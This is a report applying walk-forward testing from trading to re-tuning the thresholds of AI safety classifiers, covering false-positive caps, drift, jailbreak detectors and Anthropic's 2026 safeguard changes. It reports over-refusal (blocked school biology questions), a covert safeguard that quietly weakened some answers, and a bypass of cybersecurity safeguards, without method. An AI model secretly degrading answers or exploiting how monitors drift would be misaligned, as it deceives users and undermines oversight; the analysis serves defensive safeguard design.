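Researchers can also test strategies on simulated histories, an approach known as Monte Carlo simulation. *The Three Types of Backtests* (Joubert, Sestovic and colleagues, 2024) reviews it alongside walk-forward testing and the resampling of past data. Sun and Lyuu trained a neural network to generate new price paths resembling the old ones. In artificial markets where they knew the true process, testing on the network's paths led to the same verdict as testing on paths from that process for 73% to 100%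 of parameter choices. In a real market nobody knows the true process, so a strategy can pass because the simulator left out the conditions that would have made it fail.

### How much evidence a long test provides

Deep and colleagues also ran a walk-forward study, which suggests how long a convincing test might have to be. Their program looked for five patterns in the daily prices and trading volumes of 100 American shares. In each round, it used 252 trading days, about a year, to learn which patterns had been profitable, and then traded for the next 63 days. The out-of-sample record covers 34 rounds between 2015 and 2024.

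The strategy earned 0.55% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.33, and made money in 14 of the 34 windows. The p-value was 0.34, so a strategy with no true profit would produce an average at least this far from zero about a third of the time. The researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, but the result was already statistically insignificant, and a correction could only have weakened it. They also included only shares that traded throughout the period, which leaves out companies that failed, so the true return may have been lower.

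The result doesn't show that the strategy is worthless either. If the true effect were as large as the measured one, a test with 34 windows would detect it only about 12% of the time. Deep and colleagues calculate that they would need about 540 windows for an 80% chance of detecting it. At four windows a year, that is 135 years of trading, and the market would surely change in that time.

The strategy's performance may have changed even within this study. It lost an average of 0.16% a quarter in 2015–2019, when markets were calm, and gained 0.60% a quarter in the more volatile years from 2020 to 2024. The difference is not statistically significant, and the two figures don't average out to the paper's overall return, so the size of the gap is doubtful. But if the gap is real, the overall average describes neither period well, and a trader would have to know which kind of market was coming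 to know what to expect next quarter.

### The assumptions behind live use

Traders who start using the routine with real money rely on four assumptions. A walk-forward test checks the first assumption, but only for the period it covers, and does not check the other three.

1. The next window resembles the last one. Re-tuning can follow a slow change, but it always uses parameters chosen for a period that has ended. CXO Advisory's *Testing Tactical Investment Rules*, summarising a 2019 paper by López de Prado, describes walk-forward testing as implicitly assuming that market behaviour is neither largely random nor changing.
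2. Every outcome is observed. Prices are public, so a trader can work out what each candidate rule would have earned, even on trades that nobody made.
3. Other people do not react to the tuning or corrupt the data. If a small trader switches from a 20-day average to a 30-day one, the market will hardly notice, and nobody has much reason to falsify past prices in order to influence that choice.
4. Average performance is the right target, and losses are recoverable. A profit in one window can make up for a loss in another, provided that the trader still has enough money to continue.

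## How would the procedure be applied to a safety threshold?

Nobody appears to have published walk-forward re-optimisation of a safety classifier's threshold under that name. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) comes nearest, using the term "walk-forward parameter selection" for tuning the safeguards on an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency. The method replays past data with each candidate configuration and accepts only those that keep the rates of false blocks and successful attacks below set limits. The sample command sets these limits at 20% and 80% respectively, which would be far too loose for a public chatbot.

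The analogy is a proposal that combines separate literatures. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) treats the design of a model's safeguards as an optimisation problem, searching over settings and scoring them on fixed test sets. The weekly retraining schedule comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which assembled ten months of chatbot prompts from 2023, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. Each week's detector was used to classify the next week's prompts. Weekly retraining raised the share of jailbreaks detected from 95.8% to 99.7%, with the false-positive rate held at 0.1%.

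But Piet and colleagues retrained the whole detector and left open how to choose its threshold. Because they compared the detectors at the same false-positive rate, their figures don't show whether a threshold chosen one week would have kept that rate at 0.1% the next.

### Matching the parts

| Trading | Safety threshold |
|---|---|
| Trading rule | Safety classifier |
| Parameter, such as the length of a moving average | Threshold |
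| Profit or Sharpe ratio | Detection rate, under a cap on the false-positive rate |
| Market history | Logged requests and their scores |
| Next trading window | Next weeks of live traffic |
| Joined record of profits | Joined record of false positives and detections |

The objective is the part of the procedure that changes most. A trader can maximise profit, but a company that maximised detection would set the threshold at zero and block everything, so it also needs to cap the false-positive rate. Developers already report detection at a given false-positive rate. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a monitor at Anthropic in which Claude assesses the safety of its own conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful.

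The cap also makes the optimisation much simpler. Lowering the threshold never reduces detection, so the best threshold is always the lowest one that meets the cap. The company can find it without searching a grid or using any harmful examples. Overfitting is therefore a smaller danger than in trading, where Graziano's search over 901 pairs of thresholds could pick a pair that had done well by luck. Most of the risk comes from drift and from having too few benign examples. Overfitting becomes a larger danger again if the company tries many classifiers and window lengths and keeps whichever produced the best joined record.

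The company must choose the cap itself, because the data can't determine how many false alarms it should be willing to impose on its users. It must also decide whether requests inside the safety margin count towards the cap, since counting them would erode the margin.

Some classifiers that reason before giving a verdict produce almost no intermediate scores, which leaves little room to tune a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined one such classifier and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one.

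### The algorithm

Suppose a company re-tunes its threshold every four weeks:

1. **Fix the terms.** Choose the classifier, the cap, the window lengths and the schedule before the first round.
2. **Take the last window.** Collect the scores of the benign requests in it.
3. **Set the threshold.** Choose the lowest threshold that meets the cap on those scores.
4. **Freeze it.** Leave the threshold alone for the next four weeks.
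5. **Score the next window.** Record the false-positive rate and the detection rate.
6. **Roll on.** Move both windows forward four weeks and return to step 2.

If the cap is α, the calculation in step 3 is:

threshold = lowest *t* for which (benign scores at or above *t*) / (all benign scores) ≤ α

This is essentially the 1 − α quantile of the benign scores. With a cap of 1% and 6,400 benign requests, the threshold is the 64th-highest score. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula to set thresholds for jailbreak detectors. Steps 2 and 5 assume the company knows which requests were benign and which were harmful. However, Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that such labels typically don't arrive in real time.

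Security companies already do something close to step 3. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a Cisco method for detectors that engineers retrain often. At each release, the engineers use benign samples to convert the new model's raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.5 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A customer can then keep the same threshold across releases. The scale also covers several thresholds at once, so a customer could block at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and send an alert at 1%.

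Berlin gives a rule for the number of benign samples needed, where *p* is the target false-positive rate and *r* is the acceptable relative error:

samples ≈ 4 / (*r*² × *p*)

To keep the error within about a quarter of the target, a company needs 6,400 benign samples for a 1% target and 64,000 for 0.1%. A service with 10 million requests a day receives 64,000 in under ten minutes. Traders have far less data for each choice. By default, the trading program in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) uses 504 days of data to choose settings for the next 126 days. A large AI company could reverse this ratio and use one week of traffic to choose a threshold for the next four weeks. It would probably still want a full week of data, because people ask different things on weekdays and at weekends.

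A large calibration sample won't help if its prompts differ from those the detector will screen in use. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. One detector, tested with four language models, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign ToxicChat prompts. Calibrating on a ToxicChat sample of the same size as the Dolly one gave a lower rate, so sample size didn't cause the excess false positives.

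*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found an even larger gap in a test of safeguards for AI agents. Its thresholds flagged none of the 192 legitimate cases used for calibration. On 192 new legitimate cases with different task templates and source formats, they flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for another. With a calibration sample of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a rate above about 1.6%. The in-sample window should therefore consist of the service's own traffic, including any new product or group of users the threshold will have to handle.

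### Two efficiency ratios

A safety threshold has two kinds of performance, so it needs two versions of walk-forward efficiency:

false-positive ratio = out-of-sample false-positive rate / cap

detection ratio = out-of-sample detection rate / in-sample detection rate

The cap can replace the in-sample false-positive rate because step 3 makes them almost equal. A false-positive ratio of 1 is on target, and a higher ratio is worse. A detection ratio below 1 means the classifier catches less than it did in-sample.

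Either ratio can look excellent because the other has gone wrong. Shire and Kim (2026) show this with probes in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each probe's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version without changing the probe or its threshold. In 10 of 18 tests, the probe flagged benign prompts at least twice as often as before.

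In the worst case, an update to the Mistral 7B model raised the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 15.1%. Detection also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%. The same calculation, applied to two versions of a model rather than two periods, gives a detection ratio of 2.0 and a false-positive ratio of about 15, so the detection ratio is misleading on its own. A different Mistral update cut false positives by roughly 95% but also lowered detection from 73.8% to 36.5%.

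An average detection ratio can also hide the fact that a detector has stopped catching one type of attack. For one detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of one family of jailbreaks from 11.4% to 100%. Many prompts in that family had nearly the same score, so a small change in the threshold determined whether the detector caught or missed almost all of them. A company should therefore record detection separately for each known type of attack.

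### An example with benign drift

Suppose that benign and harmful scores are normally distributed, with means of 0 and 3 respectively and a standard deviation of 1 each. The scores here are not limited to the range from 0 to 1. With a 1% cap on the false-positive rate, the threshold is 2.33, and the classifier detects 75% of harmful requests.

Benign scores then rise by 0.3 in each window, perhaps because more security professionals are using the service and their legitimate questions look slightly more suspicious. Harmful scores stay the same. One company keeps the original threshold, while another re-tunes its threshold at the start of each window using data from the previous window.

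| Window | Frozen threshold: false positives | Frozen threshold: detection | Re-tuned threshold | Re-tuned: false positives | Re-tuned: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 75% | 2.33 | 2.1% | 75% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 75% | 2.63 | 2.1% | 65% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 75% | 2.93 | 2.1% | 53% |

Re-tuning stops the false-positive rate from growing, but the rate stays above 1% because the threshold is always one window out of date. Re-tuning twice as often would halve the drift between rounds and bring the rate down to about 1.5%. The company could also aim for 0.4% in-sample to get 1% out-of-sample, if it could rely on the drift continuing at the same speed.

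Detection falls because the threshold rises with the benign scores while the harmful scores stay the same. The detection ratio does not show this drop. In every round, the new threshold catches the same share of harmful requests out-of-sample as in-sample, so the ratio stays at 100% even as detection falls from 75% to 53%. The company therefore also has to compare detection in each window with detection in the first. By the third window, it is 71% of its original level.

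The detection rate is lower because the average benign and harmful scores moved closer together, from 3 points apart at the start to 2.1 by the third window, not because of a mistake in the tuning. Even a threshold that met the 1% cap exactly in that window would detect only 41% of harmful requests. To meet the cap and still detect 75%, the company would need a better classifier.

The service described earlier receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. In the third window, the frozen threshold would cause about 770,000 false alarms a day and miss 25 harmful requests, while the re-tuned threshold would cause about 214,000 false alarms and miss 47. Re-tuning would therefore prevent more than half a million false alarms a day but let through 22 more harmful requests. That could be a good trade if the harmful requests are for mild insults, but a terrible one if they are for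 help with biological weapons.

Re-tuning would work much better if harmful scores rose at the same rate as benign ones. It would still hold false positives at 2.1%, and detection would stay at about 83%. Something like this often happens when a company updates the underlying model. Shire and Kim found that updates barely changed how well their probes ranked harmful prompts above benign ones, even when the false-positive rate changed a lot. In nine of the tests, they reset the threshold using stored benign prompts, and the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. Detection stayed near or above its original level in seven of the nine, but fell in the two tests of the Mistral update, from 39.6% to 35.1% and from 71.3% to 62.6%.

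Tehabsim and colleagues found a much larger loss of detection when they calibrated on real users' prompts instead of curated ones. For one detector on Llama 2, false positives fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, but average detection across 12 types of jailbreak also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0%. The threshold calibrated on curated prompts had caught so many attacks partly because it flagged nearly a quarter of ordinary prompts.

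Real drift is also less regular than 0.3 per window. Shire and Kim had to allow for changes in the spread of benign scores, as well as their average, to explain most of the changes in false-positive rates. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) fixed a malware detector's threshold to target a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The actual rate was 0.05% in November 2019, 0.62% in February 2020 and 0.05% again in May. A company that re-tuned on February's files would have raised the threshold to fix a problem that was gone by May, and might then have missed more malware.

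### What transfers best

The method transfers best to controlling false positives among ordinary users who aren't trying to defeat the system. Benign requests are plentiful, so a company can measure changes in their scores quickly. These users also have little reason to alter their requests to influence the next threshold, whereas an attacker may change theirs to score lower. If the threshold is slightly wrong for a few weeks, the usual result is some extra refusals or weaker answers, which the next re-tuning can reduce.

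Berlin makes a similar distinction, writing that malicious data drift rapidly while benign data stay comparatively stable. That is a reasonable starting point, but his test can't confirm it, because he divided credit-card transactions at random instead of by date and so measured sampling error rather than drift. Benign data can also change abruptly. In another of the malware tests, the detector sent 0.09% of benign files built with familiar software tools for further analysis, but 29.9% of those built with tools it hadn't seen. The launch of a popular new coding product could cause a similar jump for an AI company, and a threshold frozen for four weeks would be wrong for most of that time.

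The time-ordered split helps even a safety team that never re-tunes automatically. If the team splits three months of logs at random, a jailbreak that first appeared in the third month can end up in both the tuning data and the test data. The safeguard will then seem better at catching new attacks than it is. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on their first month of data and found that its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. A random split would have hidden most of that rise, because the tuning data would have included examples from every month.

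The routine also leaves a dated record of each choice. For every round, the team can save the threshold, the cap, the classifier version, the dates of the in-sample window and the results that followed. If a harmful request gets through, an investigator can see which threshold was in force that day and what the team knew when choosing it. Shire and Kim kept a comparable record of their research. They reported all 137 entries, most of them predictions, including the predictions that failed and some entries written only after seeing the results. A safety team that did the same would find it harder to forget the months in which its threshold performed badly.

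## How have developers re-tuned deployed safeguards?

The best-documented example is Anthropic, which changed the safeguards on its Claude models at least five times in the first nine months of 2026. The company gave its reasons each time, but described none of the changes as part of a regular schedule. Its record still shows what prompts a company to re-tune a safeguard, what it changes and which results it publishes.

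### Constitutional Classifiers

In 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and block. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

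The second version, from early 2026, is the two-stage system described earlier, in which a probe that uses little compute runs before a larger classifier. The classifier reads each request together with the response, which more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in tests by human attackers. The classifier alone would have increased compute by 50%, but with the probe in front, the whole system adds only about 1%. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system's refusal rate was 0.05%, 87% lower than the first version's.

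Anthropic measured those refusals on real traffic, much as a walk-forward test would. But the two refusal rates come from different periods, so part of the drop could reflect a change in what people asked. The evidence on detection comes from testers who made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. That test was demanding, but it didn't measure what share of the harmful requests in that month's traffic the system caught.

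The improvement also came from a new design rather than a new threshold.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations. Fable 5 was available to the public, with Claude Opus 4.8 as its fallback. Its enlarged safety margin was widest in biology and chemistry, where most requests went to Opus 4.8.

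Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch quickly. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure counts every fallback, including correct ones. It is also much harder to interpret than the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 50 requests with the same independent chance of being flagged, a rate of 5% per session would mean that about 1 request in 1,000 was flagged.

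The average is also a poor guide to what any particular group of users experiences. In June, for *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester called seconds0 gave both models 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
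| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The test was small, but its result fits Anthropic's later statement that almost all biology queries were blocked at launch. For a biology student, the false-positive rate may have been close to 100%. The mix of tasks matters in less extreme cases too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index.

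Users soon complained. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", but he hoped the company could tune them over time.

Later that week, Fable 5 answered the protein question normally. Anthropic had said it was tuning the biology and cybersecurity classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests, but it had not said whether this meant moving a threshold. The anonymous tester had warned that the company could re-tune the classifier without changing the model, so an outsider's measurement may be out of date within days.

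### Hidden and visible safeguards

One of the safeguards was originally invisible to users. If a request seemed to concern developing frontier language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful. The company was worried about speeding up rival developers that might lack comparable safeguards. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

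Goldman (2026) reports the backlash in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Lambert did accept, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, even though they could frustrate users.

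Within two days, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback, which it warned would produce more false positives. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be broader to stay robust. Anthropic said it had chosen a hidden safeguard, which can be narrower, so that it could launch quickly with very few false positives.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this reasoning but thinks Anthropic made a serious mistake. If users know a company may secretly weaken some answers, many more will worry about it than are ever affected. He would rather have a visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often. This seems right. A visible safeguard is also easier to tune, because Anthropic uses reports of mistaken flags to tune its classifiers, and users can't report a false positive they never notice.

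The episode also suggests that a cap on false positives can be easy to meet with a hidden safeguard but difficult with a visible one, so a company that changes what users see may have to reconsider the cap too.

### A reported bypass and a new classifier

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. The company couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

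Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because it had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and because several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives a reason for the government's concern. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so an easy way to remove them could create a national security risk.

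Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in the report. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The company didn't say how many more.

The 99% is closer to an in-sample result than an out-of-sample one, because Anthropic built the classifier to stop that technique. It is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop the next one. Even so, retraining was probably a better response than moving the threshold. A lower threshold would have affected every kind of cybersecurity request to block one, and might still have missed it if the classifier gave it a low score. Waiting for a scheduled re-tuning could also have left a known weakness open for weeks.

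After the relaunch, Anthropic published a proposed scale for the severity of bypasses and a list that sorts cybersecurity tasks into four categories: prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses and benign uses. Dual uses are tasks that can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic intends to block the first two categories and allow the last. It expects to allow many low-risk dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other models can already find, but blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin.

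A false-positive rate needs a list like this because counting low-risk dual uses as benign will make the rate much higher, even with the same classifier and threshold.

### Fewer false positives in August and September

On 7 August, Anthropic announced the biology safeguard rewrite mentioned earlier, which cut fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The company had spent several weeks on the new rules, with comments from internal and external experts. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology became much less likely to trigger a fallback, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered one.

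Anthropic defended the strict launch policy in the same post. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The company had therefore accepted many false positives for a time so that people in other fields could use the model.

The company checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but published no detection rate. That rate can't be worked out from the 85% reduction in fallbacks. Suppose a service has 10,000 biology fallbacks a day, 10 of which involve harmful requests. If the total falls to 1,500, the reduction is 85% whether the new classifier still catches all 10 or only 5.

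Anthropic's August post applies the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general, while its *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. A pharmacologist would probably have seen some improvement under the first description, but could have seen almost none under the second.

The September post announcing Claude Fable 5.1 says its new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. It also says users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, will see around 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, since some interventions are correct.

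Part of the reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, though still not to develop exploits for them. If Claude Code users had previously had, for example, 100 interventions, 40 of them for this kind of search, allowing the searches would remove those 40 without making the classifier any more accurate. If better classification then removed 20 of the other 60, the total drop would be 60%, but better classification would have reduced those 60 by only a third. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the actual reduction came from each change.

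Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a more careful comparison. The company sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did. Testing both sets of safeguards on the same traffic removes the effect of drift. The main weakness is that people who chose the older models may have made different requests than Fable's users do.

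Anthropic tested detection on a fixed set of harmful examples, and Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score. That is reassuring about the kinds of misuse in the test, but because the score can't go any higher, the test can't show whether detection of harder cases has improved. It also can't replace a detection rate on later traffic, which the announcements of the June, July, August and September changes don't include.

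Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive work than Opus 5. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

### Comparison with walk-forward practice

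| Change in 2026 | What prompted it | What Anthropic changed | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Constitutional Classifiers | Remaining weaknesses, refusals and computing costs | Classifier design | Refusals of harmless queries fell from 0.38% to 0.05% |
| Visible safeguard, June | Public criticism | What users see, and how broadly the safeguard applies | More false positives expected, with no rate |
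| Cybersecurity classifier, July | A reported bypass and export controls | Training | Over 99% of one technique blocked; more benign coding requests flagged |
| Biology classifier, August | Known false positives | Written policy and training data | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing |
| Cybersecurity safeguards, September | Customer complaints and a new model | Permitted uses and classifier | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session |

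Anthropic didn't report moving the threshold of an unchanged classifier in any of these cases, although some of the tuning in June may have involved that. Changing the threshold couldn't have fixed its main problem in June, because the classifier apparently did a poor job of distinguishing school biology from dangerous research.

An automatic routine that capped false positives on biology questions at 1% would have raised the threshold anyway. It would have removed the safety margin in one step unless Anthropic had excluded requests inside the margin from the cap.

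The published results cover harmless queries, one bypass technique, biology fallbacks and Claude Code sessions, so they also can't be joined into one continuous record like the one Pardo made from his 30 trading periods. Anthropic may have a consistent record that it doesn't publish. A public version would need to give the false-positive rate for the same groups of users every month and a detection rate measured the same way each time.

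The company's privacy rules limit what it could put in such a record. It keeps traffic from Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to help reduce false positives, and then deletes it in almost all cases. That is long enough for a rolling in-sample window of four weeks, but an anchored window would be possible only if the company kept the scores after deleting the conversations. Even then, it couldn't run a new classifier on last quarter's requests. Since September, some business customers have been able to use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their traffic. If their requests differ from those in the remaining logs, a threshold fitted to those logs may work poorly for them.

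### The November release pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a different response to imperfect safeguards, writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety and security keep pace with development.

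Amodei also delayed the training of the next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect the models already available.

The re-tuning procedure in the previous section has no equivalent of this pause. Even a terrible classifier has a threshold that meets the cap, because the company can always set it so high that the classifier flags almost nothing. To know when to hold a model back, the company also needs a minimum detection rate. It would release the model only if some threshold *t* satisfied both conditions:

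false-positive rate at *t* ≤ cap, and detection rate at *t* ≥ minimum

In the earlier example of benign drift, a threshold that met the 1% cap in the third window detected only 41% of harmful requests. If the company also required 75% detection, no threshold would meet both requirements. The company could then improve the classifier, limit access to vetted users, accept more false positives or delay the release.

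In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards it knew were too broad, accepting more false positives. In November, it chose to delay instead. Amodei wants the law to require a similar choice from every developer by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

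## Does the last window predict the next one?

A threshold fitted to last month's requests will suit next month's only if the two months are alike. Traffic can change even when nobody is trying to defeat the classifier, for instance when students sit exams or a new product brings in thousands of programmers. Re-tuning can cope with some of these changes, but how well depends on how suddenly they happen and how much past data the company uses in each round.

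### The length of the window

A short in-sample window contains only recent data, but there is less of it, so chance has more influence on the result. If the true false-positive rate is *p* and the company measures it on *n* independent benign requests, the standard error is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a true rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points with 1,000 benign requests and 0.03 points with 100,000. The measured rate would usually fall between 0.4% and 1.6% with the smaller sample, and between 0.94% and 1.06% with the larger one. A company that uses 1,000 requests to set a threshold for a 1% cap could easily get a rate of 1.5% in the next window, even if nothing about the traffic changes.

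A large service collects 100,000 benign requests within minutes, but the company running it still has this problem if it wants to check the rate for a small group, such as toxicologists, or if people have to label the requests by hand. Real requests also aren't independent, so a company learns less from fifty similar questions from one user than from one question each from fifty users.

A longer window reduces the noise but may include data from an earlier regime. Suppose that a threshold's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 2% when a new group of users arrived, and that the company has received 1,000 benign requests since then. It could estimate the current rate from those alone or add some older requests:

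| Older requests added | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.44 points | 0.44 points |
| 250 | 1.8% | 0.38 points | 0.43 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.27 points | 0.57 points |
| 9,000 | 1.1% | 0.10 points | 0.91 points |

The last column combines the noise with the bias from the old data. Adding 250 older requests helps very slightly, because the drop in noise outweighs the added bias. Adding 9,000 makes the estimate precise but wrong. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007) makes the general point that a forecaster can sometimes do better by keeping some data from before a break. If the company had 100,000 requests from the new regime, though, older ones would barely reduce the noise, and the company might as well drop them.

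The company usually doesn't know when the regime changed, so it has to pick a window length by trial and error. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in malware using batches of 50 samples. Smaller batches can reveal a change sooner, but they gave noisier results, and larger ones did little better in small trials. Fifty requests would be far too few for setting a threshold with a 1% cap on false positives, since the company would expect only half a false positive per batch.

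### Gradual drift and sudden breaks

Rolling windows can follow gradual drift. In the earlier example, benign scores rose by 0.3 in each window, and re-tuning held the false-positive rate at 2.1%. Now suppose that the scores rise by 0.9 all at once, at the start of a window, and then stay there. The threshold comes from the old regime, so the false-positive rate jumps from 1% to 7.7% until the next re-tuning. What happens after that depends on how much old data the company keeps:

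| Windows since the break | In-sample data: last window only | In-sample data: last six windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With the short in-sample window, the company's threshold is wrong for one window and then right. With the long one, full recovery takes six re-tunings, which would be 24 weeks on a four-week schedule. An anchored window would never allow a full recovery. After a break with a known date, such as a product launch, a company should therefore discard the older data instead of waiting for it to drop out of the window.

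Both patterns appear in tests of malware detectors. *AsmRAG* (2026) divided its test files into four successive periods between June 2023 and December 2024. One widely used detector, EMBER, declined steadily, with F1 scores of 0.948, 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A company could keep up with a change that slow. In *MARD* (2026), detectors using a fixed set of features performed acceptably on Android apps from 2017 and 2018 but got much worse from 2019. Yearly results can make a fast decline look like a sudden break, but anyone re-tuning once a year would have been unprepared for either.

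Berruz Chungata and colleagues list a third pattern, recurring drift, in which earlier conditions return. This might happen every exam season with a chatbot popular with students. A routine that uses only the last window would tune the threshold for exams just as they ended. When the next exam season began, the company could do better by starting from the threshold that worked in the previous one.

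### Evidence from malware detection

Malware researchers have dated collections of apps that go back more than a decade, whereas public records of chatbot traffic are much shorter. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, to check whether published detectors were as good as they seemed. They set three rules for a fair test:

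1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The malware and the harmless apps in each test period must have the same range of dates. Otherwise, a detector can get a good score by distinguishing old apps from new ones.
3. The test data must contain a realistic share of malware.

The researchers applied these rules to two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. They first mixed apps from all three years in both the training and test data, then trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. They also tried retraining every month with the correct label for every app.

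| Detector | F1, dates mixed | F1, trained on 2014 only | F1, retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Most of the errors in the realistic test were misses. Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and raised 965 false alarms, while MaMaDroid missed 5,689 and raised 274. Benign scores would have given little sign of these misses, which is a problem for a routine that sets its threshold from benign scores alone.

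Pendlebury and colleagues also tuned the share of malware in the training data, which works somewhat like a threshold because a higher share makes a detector flag more apps. They chose the value that did best on the last four months of 2014, allowing at most 10% of verdicts to be wrong, and kept it for the next two years. MaMaDroid's F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.53 and its misses fell by more than half, to 2,689, but its false alarms rose 15-fold, to 4,160. Drebin's F1 rose by only 0.04. A setting chosen on one window can evidently still help two years later.

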